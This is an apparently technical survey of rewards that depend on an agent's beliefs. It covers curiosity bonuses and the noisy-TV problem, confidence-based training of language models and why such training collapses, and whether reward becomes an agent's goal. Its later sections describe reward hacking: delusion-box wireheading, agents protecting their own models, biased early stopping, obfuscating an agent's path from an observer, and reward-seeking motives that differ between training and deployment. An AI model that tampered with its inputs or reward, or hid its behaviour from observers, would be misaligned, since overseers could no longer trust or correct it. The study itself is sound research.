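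In the Tiger problem, opening either door hides the tiger again, so an agent can create new uncertainty to resolve. If the agent is rewarded only for information gain measured from b̂, with no prize and no penalty for listening or for opening the tiger's door, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other and then open a door. This yields 0.151 nats per step, compared with 0.135 for opening at a lead of one and 0.126 for waiting for a lead of three. The ordinary Tiger agent also waits for a lead of two, so the two agents differ only in their choice of door. The agent rewarded for information gains the same amount whichever door it opens.

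An agent chooses by what it expects to learn, but a single observation can leave it less certain, as when a sound in the Tiger problem contradicts its belief. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose search returns a misleading document. An observer should therefore judge a choice by what the agent expected to learn when it chose, not by the result.

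Agents with these rewards also investigate things that have no bearing on their task. Curtis, Kaelbling and Jain (2022), in *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects*, simulated a robot in front of furniture whose doors and drawers might open in several ways. One of the planners they compared added a bonus for low entropy to the task reward. When the robot only had to put an object on a shelf, it didn't need to learn how any joint worked. An ordinary planner scored 9.02 out of 10, but the planner with the entropy bonus scored 3.91 because it tried to reduce its uncertainty anyway. But in a version of Tiger where the agent has to wait several times before it hears anything, the bonus raised the score from −0.02 to 3.95.

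Curtis and colleagues propose a different reward over beliefs. Their planner samples several states the world might be in, finds the best plan for each, and tries each plan in the other sampled states. If the results vary, the uncertainty matters to the task, and the agent receives a bonus for reducing that variation. The bonus disappears once the same plan is best in all the remaining possible states. With this reward, the robot scored 9.02 on the shelf task. It scored 5.21 on a task that required opening one particular door, and no other planner scored above 1.03 on that task. An observer would struggle to tell this agent from one with an ordinary goal, because it investigates only what the goal requires.

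### Learning how the world works

An agent can be uncertain about the rules of its environment as well as the present state. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, with equal probability. The agent can expect to gain 0.216 nats of information about which kind of coin it is from the first toss. Once a tail comes up, the agent knows that the coin is fair and learns nothing from further tosses, although each one is still unpredictable. The kind of coin never changes, so the agent cannot expect to gain more than 0.693 nats from all the tosses together. An observer can treat the unknown rule as another hidden variable and use the same formula as for the state.

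Laurent Orseau and colleagues developed a theory of agents whose only goal is knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two versions. The entropy-seeking agent prefers observations that it considers improbable. The information-seeking agent maximises its expected information gain about which environment it is in. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), each eventually does as well as possible by its own standard in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions that it did not take. The two goals mostly agree in deterministic environments, where an unpredictable observation is always informative, but they diverge in environments that involve chance.

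### Curiosity bonuses and the screen of noise

Engineers often reward curiosity with signals that are not functions of the agent's belief. For example, a visit-count bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to the same place. In the Tiger problem, an agent that has heard one sound from each side has the same belief as one that has heard nothing, but a different visit count, so no function of the belief can reproduce the bonus.

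Novelty also depends on how often something has happened. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, distinguish it from surprise with two sequences of letters. One repeats the pattern AAAB, and the other is random, with A appearing 75% of the time. B is equally rare in both, so equally novel. But someone who has noticed the pattern will expect B in the repeating sequence and be surprised by it only in the random one, where nobody can predict it.

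Prediction error measures surprise, and it comes closer to being a belief-dependent reward. If the error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it observed, its expected value depends only on the belief and the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* splits this expected value into noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state, and information gain about the state. Before the Tiger agent has heard anything, listening has an expected error of 0.693 nats, of which 0.423 is noise and 0.270 is information gain. When the agent is certain where the tiger is, the gain is 0 but the noise is still 0.423, so an agent that wants prediction error will keep listening forever.

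Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen that shows random static. *World Discovery Models* (2019) describes an agent rewarded for prediction error as "fascinated" by such a screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) adds a version in which the agent holds the remote control and can switch on the noise.

To see how the rewards differ, suppose a small screen shows one of six symbols, chosen at random at each step, and the agent already knows that all six are equally likely. The agent's reward can depend on whether the designer counts the current symbol as part of the hidden state.

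| Reward | Symbol is not part of the state | Symbol is part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.79 for every look | 1.79 for every look |
| Information gain about the state | 0 | 1.79 for every look |
| Information gain about the rules | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on entropy | 0 | −1.79 for every step it looks away, 0 while it watches |
| Visit count for each symbol | Shrinks towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0 |

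Only information gain about the rules is safe from the screen under both descriptions. If the symbol is part of the state, the agent with the entropy penalty and the agent rewarded for information gain about the state both watch the screen. Given an off switch, the agent with the penalty uses it, and the other leaves the screen on. The visit-count bonus works with this screen only because the screen has just six symbols. A screen of 200 black-and-white pixels can show about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ pictures, so nearly every picture is new and a bonus based on picture counts hardly shrinks.

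*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, puts a tile that produces random observations next to the starting position in a grid. The entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the tile indefinitely. The information-seeking agent ignores the tile and explores the rest of the grid, because watching the tile does not change its beliefs about which environment it is in.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests learning agents on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always show the same picture, and the others show 200 random binary pixels on every visit. The score is the agent's error in predicting the fixed pictures after 35,000 steps. An agent rewarded for prediction error, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, finished with an error of 7.11. Answering "one half" for every binary pixel gives an error of 7.07, so this agent had learned essentially nothing about the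 fixed pictures. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions, Schmidhuber's other design from that year, finished at 2.94. Improvement is a rough substitute for information gain, since an agent cannot keep improving at predicting noise.

Real systems cannot calculate information gain about the rules exactly, and they must estimate how much of their prediction error is noise. *CIG* (2026) trains several networks to predict the same thing and treats the error of their average prediction as noise. Some of that error comes from ignorance the networks share, so the method overestimates the noise and makes the correction too weak. An agent trained with a wrong estimate may seek out noise or neglect something it could learn, even though its designers meant to reward information gain.

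People also fail the noise test. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looking for rewards sought out novelty even when randomness unrelated to the rewards distracted them. An observer who sees an agent watching static can conclude that it isn't trying to learn the rules only if the agent knows the static is random. If the agent suspects a hidden pattern, watching may be a reasonable way to test for one.

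Some other rewards in this literature concern what an agent can do. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) reviews empowerment, which is high when an agent's actions strongly determine its future states, and the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards a wide variety of actions and states. An agent could pursue either without being uncertain about anything.

### Stopping early, looking away and hiding

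A certainty threshold can make an agent avoid free information, which neither the entropy penalty nor information gain does. Suppose the Tiger agent earns 1 for every step on which it is at least 95% sure of the tiger's position. After a lead of two sounds, it is 97% sure. One more listen, even a free one, has a 17% chance of contradicting what it has heard and lowering its confidence to 85%, so the agent does not listen. Free information can reduce its expected reward because the threshold reward is not convex in the agent's belief. If the threshold is 98% and an agent that has not yet listened has only two listens available, it cannot reach the threshold and has no reason to listen at all.

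A reward for believing one particular thing is an ordinary goal if it equals b(s*), the probability of s*, as with the keeper who wants a warm room. But suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the tiger being on the left. At a belief of 0.5, its reward is −0.693. Listening without penalty would move the belief to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal chance, for an average reward of −1.030. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.337 in reward to avoid listening.

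An agent that wants to be at least 85% sure that the tiger is on the left listens only until the evidence suits it. With no limit on listening, it stops when it has heard one more sound from the left than from the right. This always happens eventually if the tiger is on the left, and it happens 18% of the time if the tiger is on the right. Overall, the agent has a 59% chance of reaching the belief it wants, although the tiger is on the left only 50% of the time. Each belief is correct given the evidence, and the only bias is in when the agent stops. To detect it, an observer has to notice that the agent stops after favourable evidence and continues after unfavourable evidence of the same strength.

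An agent whose reward is H(b) does best by staying uncertain. Listening at a belief of 0.5 would lower its reward by 0.270 nats on average, so it declines even when listening is free. Researchers who study covert control usually aim to keep someone else uncertain instead. In *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), an observer tries to predict an agent's next states from its earlier ones, and the agent makes its path as unpredictable as it can while still earning a required amount of reward. *Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs* (2021) measures the uncertainty that remains about the whole path after all the measurements, and designs policies that lower or raise it. This differs from penalising the entropy of the current belief, because a later measurement can reveal where the agent was earlier.

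In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the agent has complete information and plans to influence what an observer believes. For example, it moves around an office so that someone watching can work out which doors are locked. The observer's belief is part of the world outside the agent, so if a researcher includes it in the state, the agent has a world-state reward even though its goal concerns knowledge. An agent that wants others to be ignorant will still look at everything itself, unlike one that wants to be ignorant.

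### Expected free energy and the weight on information

A designer who adds information gain to an ordinary reward has to decide how much it is worth. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that grew out of neuroscience, appears to settle this. Malekzadeh and Plataniotis (2022), in *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that chooses plans with low expected free energy. This quantity falls when the agent expects observations that it prefers, and it also falls when the agent expects to learn about the hidden state:

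G = −E[ln P(o | C)] − expected information gain

C is a probability distribution over observations that represents the agent's preferences. The agent prefers observations that have a high probability under C.

In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (July 2026), Cooper and Velasquez proved that minimising expected free energy, G, is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP with information gain at a weight of 1. They begin with problems in which the hidden state never changes and an agent looks as often as it likes, with a penalty c per look, before committing to a final action. For a look, G is c − I(b) plus the average of the best G after the look, where I(b) is the expected information gain. For a final action, G is minus the expected reward. If V = −G, the value of a look is −c + I(b) plus the average of the best V after the look, and the value of a final action is its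 expected reward. This is the recursion for a ρ-POMDP in which ρ adds I(b) to the reward for a look and adds nothing for a final action. The two calculations agree at the final step and use the same formula at each earlier step, so they agree throughout and give the same best actions.

Another proof covers agents that move between observations, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden part of the state. It applies to scanning a patient but not to drilling into a wall to see what is inside.

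In active inference, preferences are logarithms of probabilities, so they are measured in nats, like information gain. Before their proof, Cooper and Velasquez make the important decision to replace these preferences with the ordinary reward, which treats one point of reward as one nat. The Tiger payoffs of +10 and −100 then mean that the agent's preference distribution makes the prize e¹¹⁰ (about 6 × 10⁴⁷) times as probable as the tiger.

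The experiments compared an agent with a weight of 1 to an agent that plans equally far ahead for reward alone. In the diagnosis problem, the agent chooses between two tests before naming one of four conditions. In the bandit problem, it inspects four options to find the best one. In the inspection problem, it looks for faults in eight components, and missing a fault carries a very large penalty. The last problem is a test with two states, in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

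| Problem | Success, reward only | Success, weight 1 | Average reward, reward only | Average reward, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5% | 99.5% | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| Diagnosis | 89.2% | 97.1% | −2.37 | −1.50 |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 87.3% | 5.65 | 6.27 |
| Inspection | 73.0% | 87.9% | −17.85 | −20.60 |
| Two-state test | 90.5% | 97.1% | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The information bonus improves accuracy in every problem except Tiger, where there is only one way to look. It helps most when there are many states. On a grid of 64 cells with one hidden target, the agent succeeded 66.5% of the time with the bonus and 2.5% without it. In a rock-collecting problem with eight rocks to check, the bonus raised the average reward from 11.75 to 19.57, though a weight of 5 did slightly better, at 20.82.

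By definition, no agent can earn more reward on average than one that plans perfectly for reward alone. The bonus can raise the reward only because the planners look just a few steps ahead (three in the diagnosis problem, for example) and miss the later benefits of information. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 two-state problems at random and checked whether a weight of 1 was close to the best weight for reward. It was close in 9% of the problems with one step of planning, 22% with two and 32% with three. These results give little support for using a weight of 1 in every problem.

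In the two-state test, too large a weight makes the agent look more often than is best for reward. Each look reduces reward by 0.1 and is right 75% of the time. The agent that plans for reward alone looked 3.22 times on average, and the agent with a weight of 1 looked 5.55 times. These averages closely match those for stopping when one state leads by two looks (3.2) and by three looks (5.57). Waiting for a lead of three raises the agent's confidence from 90% to 96%, which adds about 0.13 to its reward, but the extra looks subtract about 0.24.

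Cooper and Velasquez attribute the over-exploration to the mild penalty for a wrong answer. They support this with a formula for the smallest weight at which an agent that plans one step ahead should look before answering, and they report a value of 0.60 for this problem. But the formula gives about −3.1 with the problem's own numbers, so looking once is worthwhile even without a bonus, and the reward-only agent did look. The relevant threshold is the weight at which the agent starts to require a lead of three, which is about 0.63 if its planning has no limit.

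In the same problem, the effect of an information weight of 1 depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every payoff and cost by ten doesn't change an ordinary agent's behavior, but the agent with an information weight of 1 now stops at a lead of two, because information is worth a tenth as much relative to reward. Dividing the original payoffs and costs by ten instead makes it wait for a lead of five. This takes 9.9 looks on average, and their cost cancels out its expected winnings, so it does no better than an agent that guesses without looking.

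Cooper and Velasquez discuss changing the units of information but not the units of reward. If information were measured in bits, the equivalent weight would be 0.69, not the 1.44 they give, because a bit is 0.693 nats.

An observer should therefore leave the weight free when fitting this reward to an agent's behaviour. The penalty for observing also matters. Cooper and Velasquez ran a Tiger agent that was rewarded for information and penalized for listening, but received no reward for what was behind the doors. It never listened, because each listen carried a penalty of 1 and could bring at most 0.27 nats. An agent can thus fail to seek knowledge even when knowledge is its only positive goal.

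### Delusion boxes and misread beliefs

A reward that works well in training can fail once the agent can interfere with its own senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent write its own inputs. Among the agents it considers, a reinforcement-learning agent, whose goal is a high reward signal, can use the box to feed itself that signal. After that it has little to do except protect its own code, and under reasonable assumptions it behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. A prediction-seeking agent, whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly, can use the box to make them perfectly predictable. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a particular pattern of inputs, can write that pattern.

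Ring and Orseau found that only the fourth, the knowledge-seeking agent, behaves as one would expect. It learns nothing new about the world from inputs that it writes itself, so it has no reason to enter the box. The same is true of an agent with an entropy penalty, provided its belief takes the box into account, because the world outside keeps changing while the agent watches its own inputs, and its uncertainty grows. But an agent that wants to stay uncertain has good reason to enter.

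Hibbard's belief-based reward fixes the other agents' problems, but he notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that it requires an accurate model. He adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Everitt and colleagues examine this remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The reward function receives the agent's belief as a list of numbers, and different models may encode the same belief differently. One model may represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stays the same, the agent will pursue the opposite of its old goal once the new model is in use, although nothing in the world has changed.

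An agent that foresees this may try to prevent changes to its model, or to make the reward function change along with it. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental goal, since the agent wants to keep the old model only as a means to its reward. Designers can remove the incentive by making the agent plan as though it will keep using its present model. The agent then has no reason to protect or alter the model. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

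Swapping the labels doesn't change an entropy penalty, because (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, but changing the model's confidence does. Suppose the Tiger agent could replace its model with one in which listening is right 99% of the time instead of 85%. After a single sound, its belief would have an entropy of 0.056 instead of 0.423, although the agent would have learned nothing extra. The agent gains from the change if its reward is computed with whatever model it has at the time. If it instead judges its future by its present model, it expects the overconfident successor to stop listening too soon, so it has a reason to keep its present model.

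Even an agent with a stable model can earn reward by entering beliefs that the reward function misreads. In a neural network, the belief may be a pattern of activity that nobody has fully decoded. A designer who wants to reward certainty might instead reward a pattern that usually accompanies it, and the agent could learn to produce that pattern without having evidence that justifies certainty. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with no incentive to alter its model at least keeps a fixed relation between the states of the world and its beliefs, so its beliefs can in principle be read.

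The belief must also contain information about the task, so the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has succeeded. A designer can encourage this by giving the reward only when the belief makes success clear. An agent trained this way to collect diamonds will also gather proof that it has them, which an observer could mistake for a wish to be certain.

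## Checking the training for rewards paid for certainty or learning

An observer who knows how developers trained an agent has evidence that behaviour alone does not provide. The training recipe specifies the reward, and the reward's inputs show whether it could have favoured a state of belief. A reward computed from the agent's own probabilities can be high whatever the world is like, whereas a reward from a program that compares the agent's answer with the correct one depends on the world. The recipe also gives the weight of each reward term and the stage of training at which it applied. This evidence bears on the observer's prior but doesn't settle what the agent's goal is, because a reward that shaped an agent need not have become its goal.

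### Curiosity bonuses

In 2016 Houthooft and colleagues brought information gain about the rules into deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. Their method, VIME, adds a second network that predicts the result of each action. The agent keeps a probability distribution over that network's weights, which serves as its belief about how the world works. After each step it updates the distribution, and its bonus is the size of the update:

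bonus = η × KL(new distribution ‖ old distribution)

Here η is the weight of the bonus, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is 0 when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, if the first toss lands tails, the belief moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) and the agent earns 0.693. If it lands heads, the agent earns 0.057. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the expected gain of 0.216.

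Later curiosity bonuses are easier to compute but have less to do with belief. Two well-known ones, ICM and RND, reward prediction error without keeping a probability distribution over the rules. A training recipe that mentions curiosity may therefore contain no belief-dependent reward. Many recipes also include an "entropy bonus", but the entropy it rewards is the unpredictability of the agent's actions, which can be high even when the agent knows exactly where it is.

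| Term in the recipe | Inputs | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer or passed tests | The answer and an outside check | Being right |
| VIME's bonus | The agent's belief about the rules | Learning the rules |
| Prediction error | A prediction and what happened | Surprise |
| Entropy bonus | The agent's action probabilities | Varied behaviour |
| Confidence reward | A language model's next-word probabilities | Confident wording, right or wrong |
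| Agreement reward | Several answers to the same question | Consistency, right or wrong |
| Calibration reward | A stated confidence and an outside check | Knowing how likely it is to be right |

### Training a language model on its own confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers, which requires answer keys or test programs. In 2025 several groups tried rewarding the model's confidence instead.

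Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty, the average over the answer's tokens of

KL(U ‖ p) = −ln|V| − (1/|V|) Σⱼ ln pⱼ

where V is the vocabulary, p is the model's distribution over the next token, and U gives every token the same probability. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used minus the entropy of p, averaged in the same way, and called their method RENT. They remark that exploration methods mostly try to raise entropy, while theirs lowers it.

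The two rewards can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary has four words:

| Probabilities of the four words | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 2.08 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.695 | 3.57 |

RENT gives the highest score to the second row, where the model has nearly settled on one word. Self-certainty gives the highest score to the third, where the model is undecided between two words but has firmly ruled out the others. The self-certainty formula weights every word in the vocabulary equally, so most of the score comes from words the model would never use.

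Both methods train the model on the scores using an algorithm called GRPO. In Intuitor, the model writes seven answers to each problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with a small penalty for moving far from the original model. Because of the division, an answer that scores higher than six equally scored others gets the same boost whether it leads by 1 or by 0.001, so the push towards confidence doesn't fade as the scores get closer together.

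Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks.

| Model and reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
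| 1.5B, correct answers | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 |
| 1.5B, self-certainty | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 |
| 3B, before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 3B, correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| 3B, self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Much of the smaller model's gain came from learning to give a usable answer at all, since it mostly produced repetitive text before training. The larger model is a better test. Rewarding it for self-certainty produced most of the gain in mathematics that rewarding it for correct answers did, and led to better results on code, which neither version had trained on.

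Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and five sets of questions. To check whether the models were only learning to put answers in the required format, they also trained each one on a reward for correct formatting alone. RENT did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons. Its largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the score rose from 11.0% to 27.0%, compared with 15.6% for the format reward.

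For four of the five sets, however, they trained the models on the same questions they tested them on, though without the answers. On GSM8K, the exception, RENT beat the format reward for only three of the six models. The Mistral model improved by 11 points, and none of the others improved by more than 1.1. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random rewards, which carry no information about confidence. Its average over the five sets rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, about a third of the gain from RENT, which raised it to 57.7%.

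### How confidence rewards fail

These gains come early in training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that need no answer key and found that all of them first raise accuracy and then lower it.

Their explanation is easiest to follow when the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the model's most common answer to that question and 0 otherwise. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training ran to its optimum with the reward held fixed, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% in successive rounds. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. This happens whether or not the answer is correct. He and colleagues extend the argument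 to confidence rewards, which also sharpen the model's existing preferences.

They also trained a model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Yet when they trained the model on six problems that it mostly got wrong, it began to answer two unseen problems correctly. Confidence rewards may help at first because making the model more confident on one problem also makes it more confident on others where its preferred answer was already correct.

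Eventually every method collapsed. Even with the most stable settings that He and colleagues could find, accuracy fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the training problems. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Self-certainty and agreement among answers declined gradually.
- The total probability of an answer favours brevity. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers.
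- Average entropy favours repetition. If a model adds 400 tokens of predictable padding, each with an entropy of 0.01, to a 100-token answer with an average of 0.5, the average falls to 0.11.

Training on self-certainty can also fail abruptly. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on self-certainty alone. In the first 60 steps, about one pass through the problems, the average entropy of its next token fell from 2.4 nats to 0.08, and its answers shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. The model had learned to produce short templates, and its accuracy on GSM8K eventually fell to 0.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.0% by step 100. But Qwen3-1.7B, the model that He and colleagues used, still had 81% of its best GSM8K score after 200 steps. In both studies, the speed of the collapse depended heavily on the starting model, though Joarder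 and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

Rewarding agreement between answers instead led to a different failure. The answers converged on one, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.8% to 0.0% within 20 steps. Combining the two rewards delayed the collapse. Adding a penalty on the 2% of tokens most responsible for the loss of variety prevented it for the 340 steps of the experiment.

Computer code is a harder test, because two correct programs can look very different. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests, training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. Two of the authors had also worked on Intuitor. The entropy reward did best early on, reaching 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, while the model trained on test results scored 15.4% at step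 100. The model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Under all four confidence rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, and words typical of step-by-step reasoning became less than half as frequent. With the test-based reward, answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

He and colleagues recommend confidence rewards for small sets of problems, where they found no collapse. This fits the success of RENT, which trained on as few as 30 questions at a time. Jin and colleagues found that a small set gave less protection. When they rewarded self-certainty on only 279 programming problems, accuracy on those same problems declined more slowly but still fell from 16% to 10%.

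The plus and minus signs in a training recipe's formulas are also worth checking. Jin and colleagues print an expansion of the self-certainty formula with its sign reversed, and a program that followed it literally would reward the least confident answers. The scores they report rise with confidence, so the error is probably only in the text.

### Rewarding confidence only when it is justified

A model's confidence is a useful signal if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. Jin and colleagues measured this after 105 steps. The model trained on test results kept a clearer separation in confidence between correct and incorrect programs. Training on self-certainty had raised confidence in both, so high confidence was a weaker sign that a program worked.

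A calibration reward avoids this by comparing the model's confidence with whether its answer is right. The model states a probability q that its answer is right, and a checker sets y to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common penalty is the Brier score, (q − y)². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

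With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) therefore adds a point for a correct answer. An honest model's expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) uses a logarithmic score, which is related to the reward ln q(s) for an announced probability distribution.

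Calibration rewards still encourage a model to find things out. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and the model can look up the right one. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, a guess earns 0.25 on average and a known answer earns 1, so the model should accept a penalty of up to 0.75 to look it up. If only correct answers were rewarded, a guess would earn 0.5 on average and the largest acceptable penalty would be 0.5. A model trained for calibration may therefore check its facts more often than one trained for correctness, although both rewards depend on the truth. As with prediction actions, information is a means to a better score, so an observer can explain the extra checking without assuming that the model has a goal of certainty.

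### Next-token confidence and belief

A confidence reward uses the model's probabilities for its next token, which is its next action, and not its belief about the hidden state of the world. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, defines the hidden state as part of the environment, for example the parts of a computer system that a model cannot see while it operates a program, and token entropy as a property of the model's policy, its rule for choosing what to write.

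A model's next-token entropy can be lower or higher than the entropy of its belief about the world. A model asked to guess a hidden coin flip may write "heads" with a probability of 0.999. Its next-token entropy is then almost zero, but its belief about the coin should have an entropy of 0.693 nats. A model that is certain of an answer may have high next-token entropy because it is undecided between several ways of wording it.

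In most of the training described above, the model also read a mathematics problem and answered in one turn, with nothing further to observe. The problem determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner would be certain from the start, and any doubt comes from limited computation. The model never had to choose between gathering information and acting, so this training could not directly reinforce gathering information. Even if the model learned to value confidence, it might not seek evidence about a hidden state.

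Researchers could test whether a model's token probabilities express a belief by using a task where the correct belief is known. In a written version of the Tiger problem, the model would read a list of sounds and name the tiger's side. If the probability of "left" matched the Bayesian belief after each list, and moved closer to 0.5 when the text described listening as less accurate, that would be evidence that the token probabilities express a belief about the tiger. The researchers would have to repeat the test after confidence training, since that training might push the probability of every answer towards 0.99. They would also need to show that the model's decision to listen again depends on these probabilities.

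Some other rewards are more closely tied to learning. He and colleagues describe RLP, which trains a model to reason before it predicts the next token of an existing text, and rewards the information gain that the reasoning provides. The text acts as an outside check. The search reward in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* applies to a model that receives new observations, so it is more likely than Intuitor to reinforce looking things up. R-Zero, also in He and colleagues' survey, has one model write problems for another and gives the writer the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. This reward depends on the solver's uncertainty, not the writer's, so for the writer it is a fact about the world.

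### Does the reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against inferring an agent's goal from the reward used to train it. By this reasoning, a model successfully trained on a confidence reward may not want to be confident. His argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which adjust an agent's choices directly without a model of the world.

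According to Turner, a reward in such an algorithm changes the network so that the computations behind the rewarded action become more likely in similar situations. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise and move trash, because the network was processing trash and bins when the robot acted. Training would strengthen a wish for reward only if that wish had already helped to produce the action.

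Turner rejects the common objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. He points out that evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it, such as clean floors. Once a cleaning robot cares about clean floors, it has a reason not to press its own reward button, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about the button instead. Turner accepts that some agents may value reward to some degree, as some people seem to. He also says that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

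This argument fits the collapsed models well. The training that Joarder and colleagues used did not require the model to think about its certainty, and a habit of writing the same short template is enough to explain the score. A model whose goal was to know the answers to its problems would be unlikely to stop working on them.

The best reply accepts Turner's account of the algorithm but denies that it makes reward-seeking unlikely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) points out that several motives, including a wish for reward, would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the essay, uses the term "X-seeker" for a motivation that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to X. A motivation in this sense is a way to predict behaviour and need not correspond to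 a particular mechanism in the network. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has gone further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Two features of confidence training strengthen this reply. First, a pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and sounding sure of oneself, so it may have thoughts about these things before reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen them. Second, the reward stops tracking the task. When He and colleagues rewarded agreement, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and from then on training favoured whatever produced agreement over attempts to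 be right. The same happened in the self-certainty runs that collapsed. In Turner's example, by contrast, the robot earns its reward by cleaning up, so training continues to strengthen an interest in trash.

The main question is whether training strengthens a habit or a goal. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which is used to shape an agent through feedback, from a target state, which the agent acts to reach. Self-certainty is the success metric in Intuitor. It is a target state only if the trained model would also pursue it in ways that training never reinforced. The distinction matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes, motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

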